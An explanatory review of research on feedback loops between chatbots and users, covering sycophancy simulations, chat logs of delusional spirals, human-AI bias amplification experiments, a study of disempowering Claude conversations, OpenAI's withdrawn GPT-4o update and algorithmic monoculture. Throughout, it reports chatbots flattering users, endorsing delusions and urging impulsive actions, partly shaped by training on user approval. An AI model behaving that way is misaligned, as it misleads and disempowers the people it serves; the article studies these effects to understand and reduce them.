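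The simulation covered 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always impartial, only an unlucky run of misleading stories could cause a spiral, which had a less than 1% chance of happening. When it was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the false belief. The other half became sure of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way early on.

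Occasional flattery can also start a spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the share of sycophantic replies from leading models at 50–70%. If a chatbot flatters in half of its replies, the chance that its next report points to danger is

*0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × (her belief that vaccines are dangerous)*

This is 45% for an undecided user, so the reports still favour the truth on average, but 55% for a user who is 69% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Two misleading reports in a row can therefore tip the conversation towards the false belief.

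Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. Some simulated users still spiralled, because misleading claims can pile up by chance. But random claims don't depend on what the user has just said, so they tend to cancel out. When every claim was random, about 23% of simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false belief at some point in 100 rounds, compared with 50% when every reply was sycophantic.

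### Truthful flattery and forewarned users

Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. When the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one points to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so it can usually support a false worry with something true. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

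The researchers also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them and estimated how often it did. Far fewer of these users spiralled. They were most at risk from moderate flattery, because they soon noticed when a chatbot flattered them constantly and stopped believing what it reported. When the chatbot could flatter only with true statements, they found the flattery harder to detect, and more of them spiralled than when it could invent evidence. In the earlier experiment with real users, warnings about sycophancy also lowered trust, but did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right.

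### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, treats every report as new and independent evidence even if it resembles the last one, and never gets bored and leaves. Chandra and colleagues argue that because this user reasons perfectly, real people can't be expected to resist a sycophantic chatbot any better. That follows only if real people are in the same situation, and they can ask a doctor, notice that the reports are repetitive, or stop asking. But real people may also want the belief to be true or be attached to the chatbot, and the model leaves out those pressures too.

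Chandra and colleagues chose numbers they considered plausible for the simulation and report that the general pattern doesn't depend on them. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or mental illness. It can't show how many real users spiral, or what caused any particular case.

### Chat logs from people in delusional spirals

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom belonged to a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

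The researchers then tested whether delusional messages from the user or the chatbot predicted later ones from the other, after accounting for the other's own earlier messages. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. This agrees with the theory of bidirectional belief amplification described in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases strengthen each other.

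A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones. On average, those earlier messages roughly tripled the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion, while the chatbot's influence on the user raised the user's odds by about half.

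A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so it may keep endorsing a delusion simply to stay consistent with them. If so, starting a new conversation might weaken the loop, unless the chatbot's memory includes the old one. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid endorsing delusions and whether they can recover after endorsing one.

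These results are correlations, because deliberately inducing delusions in people would be unethical. An event outside the chat could prompt a run of delusional messages from both sides. The labels may also exaggerate how much the user and chatbot influence each other. The labelling model was given the three previous messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could lead it to label an ambiguous message from the user as delusional too. All 19 people had suffered severe episodes, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often such loops arise.

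### Training an AI on people, and people on the AI

Experiments can test the loop with harmless beliefs. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people glance at sets of 12 faces and judge whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

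A new group of 50 people, who had shown no overall bias when judging alone, judged each set and then saw the program's answer. Over 300 trials, the share of sets they judged "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias instead of just copying its answers.

The bias didn't grow when people replaced the program in the chain. It grew, but by less, when participants believed that the AI's answers came from a person or that a person's answers came from an AI, reaching about 55% in both cases. The AI therefore had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because of what people believed about AI.

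The program exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. When the faces don't indicate which answer a person will give, a program can predict more answers correctly by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on completely random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", after which it chose "more sad" every time. When they used accurate labels and changed just enough of them to create the same small bias, the program's bias stayed at 3 points.

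The same process can also make people more accurate. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while practice with a biased one made their estimates more biased. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two influenced them about equally.

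Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from descriptions. Of the pictures it made of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

The experiment with faces comes closest to demonstrating a full loop, since the AI learned a bias from people and passed on a larger one. But the researchers didn't train a second program on the judgements of the people who had become more biased, so they didn't show that the bias would keep growing. They also don't know how long the bias lasts. Their program gave fixed answers, while a chatbot responds to what each user says.

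### Conversations that could disempower users

The loop through training depends on which conversations users approve of. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show these things, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have such an effect.

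A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". For example, failing to correct a minor mistake counted as mild potential for distorted beliefs, and confirming a delusion as severe. The table gives approximate frequencies from a summary by Anthropic.

| What the conversation could do | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
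| Distort her value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distort her actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These frequencies are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale. The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

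Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users, for instance, sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, since many people would not return to the chat to say what happened.

The study also gives some evidence that when a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, the potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built further claims on it. When people handed over value judgements or actions, the potential for distortion usually stayed about the same. Escalation may therefore be more typical of false beliefs than of delegation. This is tentative, because a language model judged these patterns from summaries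 of groups of conversations.

### Do users reward these conversations?

The researchers also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether they concerned beliefs, values or actions.

Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. These figures are all correlations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

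The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so training may have contributed. But it continued for several months, which a single release can't fully explain. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, users may also have complained less about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those they rated.

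Training may not favour disempowering replies even when users rate them highly. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that a reward model scored highest. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. The reward model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' short-term tastes, but using it didn't reduce disempowering replies either.

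### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly using user ratings, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

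User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A few people tried it before launch, and their ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

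This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't isolate the effect of ratings. The case also doesn't show that flattered users went on to give ratings that would have made the next version worse.

### When many people use the same adviser

People who consult the same chatbot may also start to make the same decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that this could harm a group even if the advice helps each member, a risk that researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

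Suppose 11 committee members each have an 80% chance of judging a proposal correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will be right about 99% of the time. If all 11 adopt the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, every member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 90% because everyone now makes the same mistakes.

Experiments cited by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno support part of this argument. They showed that generative AI can improve one person's creative work while making different people's work more alike. Whether people's decisions also become more alike depends on how similar the advice is and how often they follow it. People who use different models, or ask in different ways, may get different advice. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue that habits formed with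 chatbots can also spread through contact between people, which would extend the effects to non-users.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that future models will learn from people whose behaviour current models have already shaped. This differs from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose information about the original data. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out AI text, but filtering wouldn't remove an essay that a person wrote herself after a chatbot changed her opinion.

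Words associated with LLMs have spread into academic writing and podcasts, which is some evidence that chatbots influence how people use language. But researchers have not traced a full loop in which AI advice changes people's decisions and those decisions change how a later model behaves. It still isn't clear that delegation is widespread enough to start such a loop.

### How well researchers have tested each link

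| Link | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| An answer changes the user's beliefs | Experiments |
| An answer changes what she writes next | Experiments on oracle requests; correlation for delusions |
| What she writes changes the next answer | Experiments on prompts; correlation for delusions |
| These effects build up into a delusion | Simulation and correlation |
| Users approve of agreeable replies | Experiments and correlation |
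| Their approval makes the next model more agreeable | One company's account of one update |
| The new model changes users' later ratings | Argument |
| Shared advice makes people more alike | Experiments on creative work; argument for decisions |
| Their changed behaviour shapes later models | Argument |

### What could break the loops

An error that the user can see may stop a conversation from escalating. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people became much less likely to follow a consistently wrong adviser when they learned the right answers. But many of the false beliefs in *Who's in Charge?* were about conspiracies or spiritual missions, and users took any new event as confirmation.

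Outside information would also help most early on. If the simulated user with the vaccine question read one true news story from elsewhere after every reply, a chatbot that always flattered her would still outweigh those stories, on average, once she was more than 60% sure of the false belief.

Dissatisfied users can give low ratings or leave. Low ratings are more likely to correct replies that lead to actions users regret than replies that lead to false beliefs, because people who adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. Leaving protects the user, but it could strengthen the feedback loop between ratings and flattery. If people who dislike flattery stop using a chatbot, the remaining ratings will come from people who like flattery more.

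The loop through training also depends on decisions that developers can change. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the new version. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, so repeated training doesn't have to make chatbots more flattering. The company also says that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time and may miss patterns that develop over long conversations.
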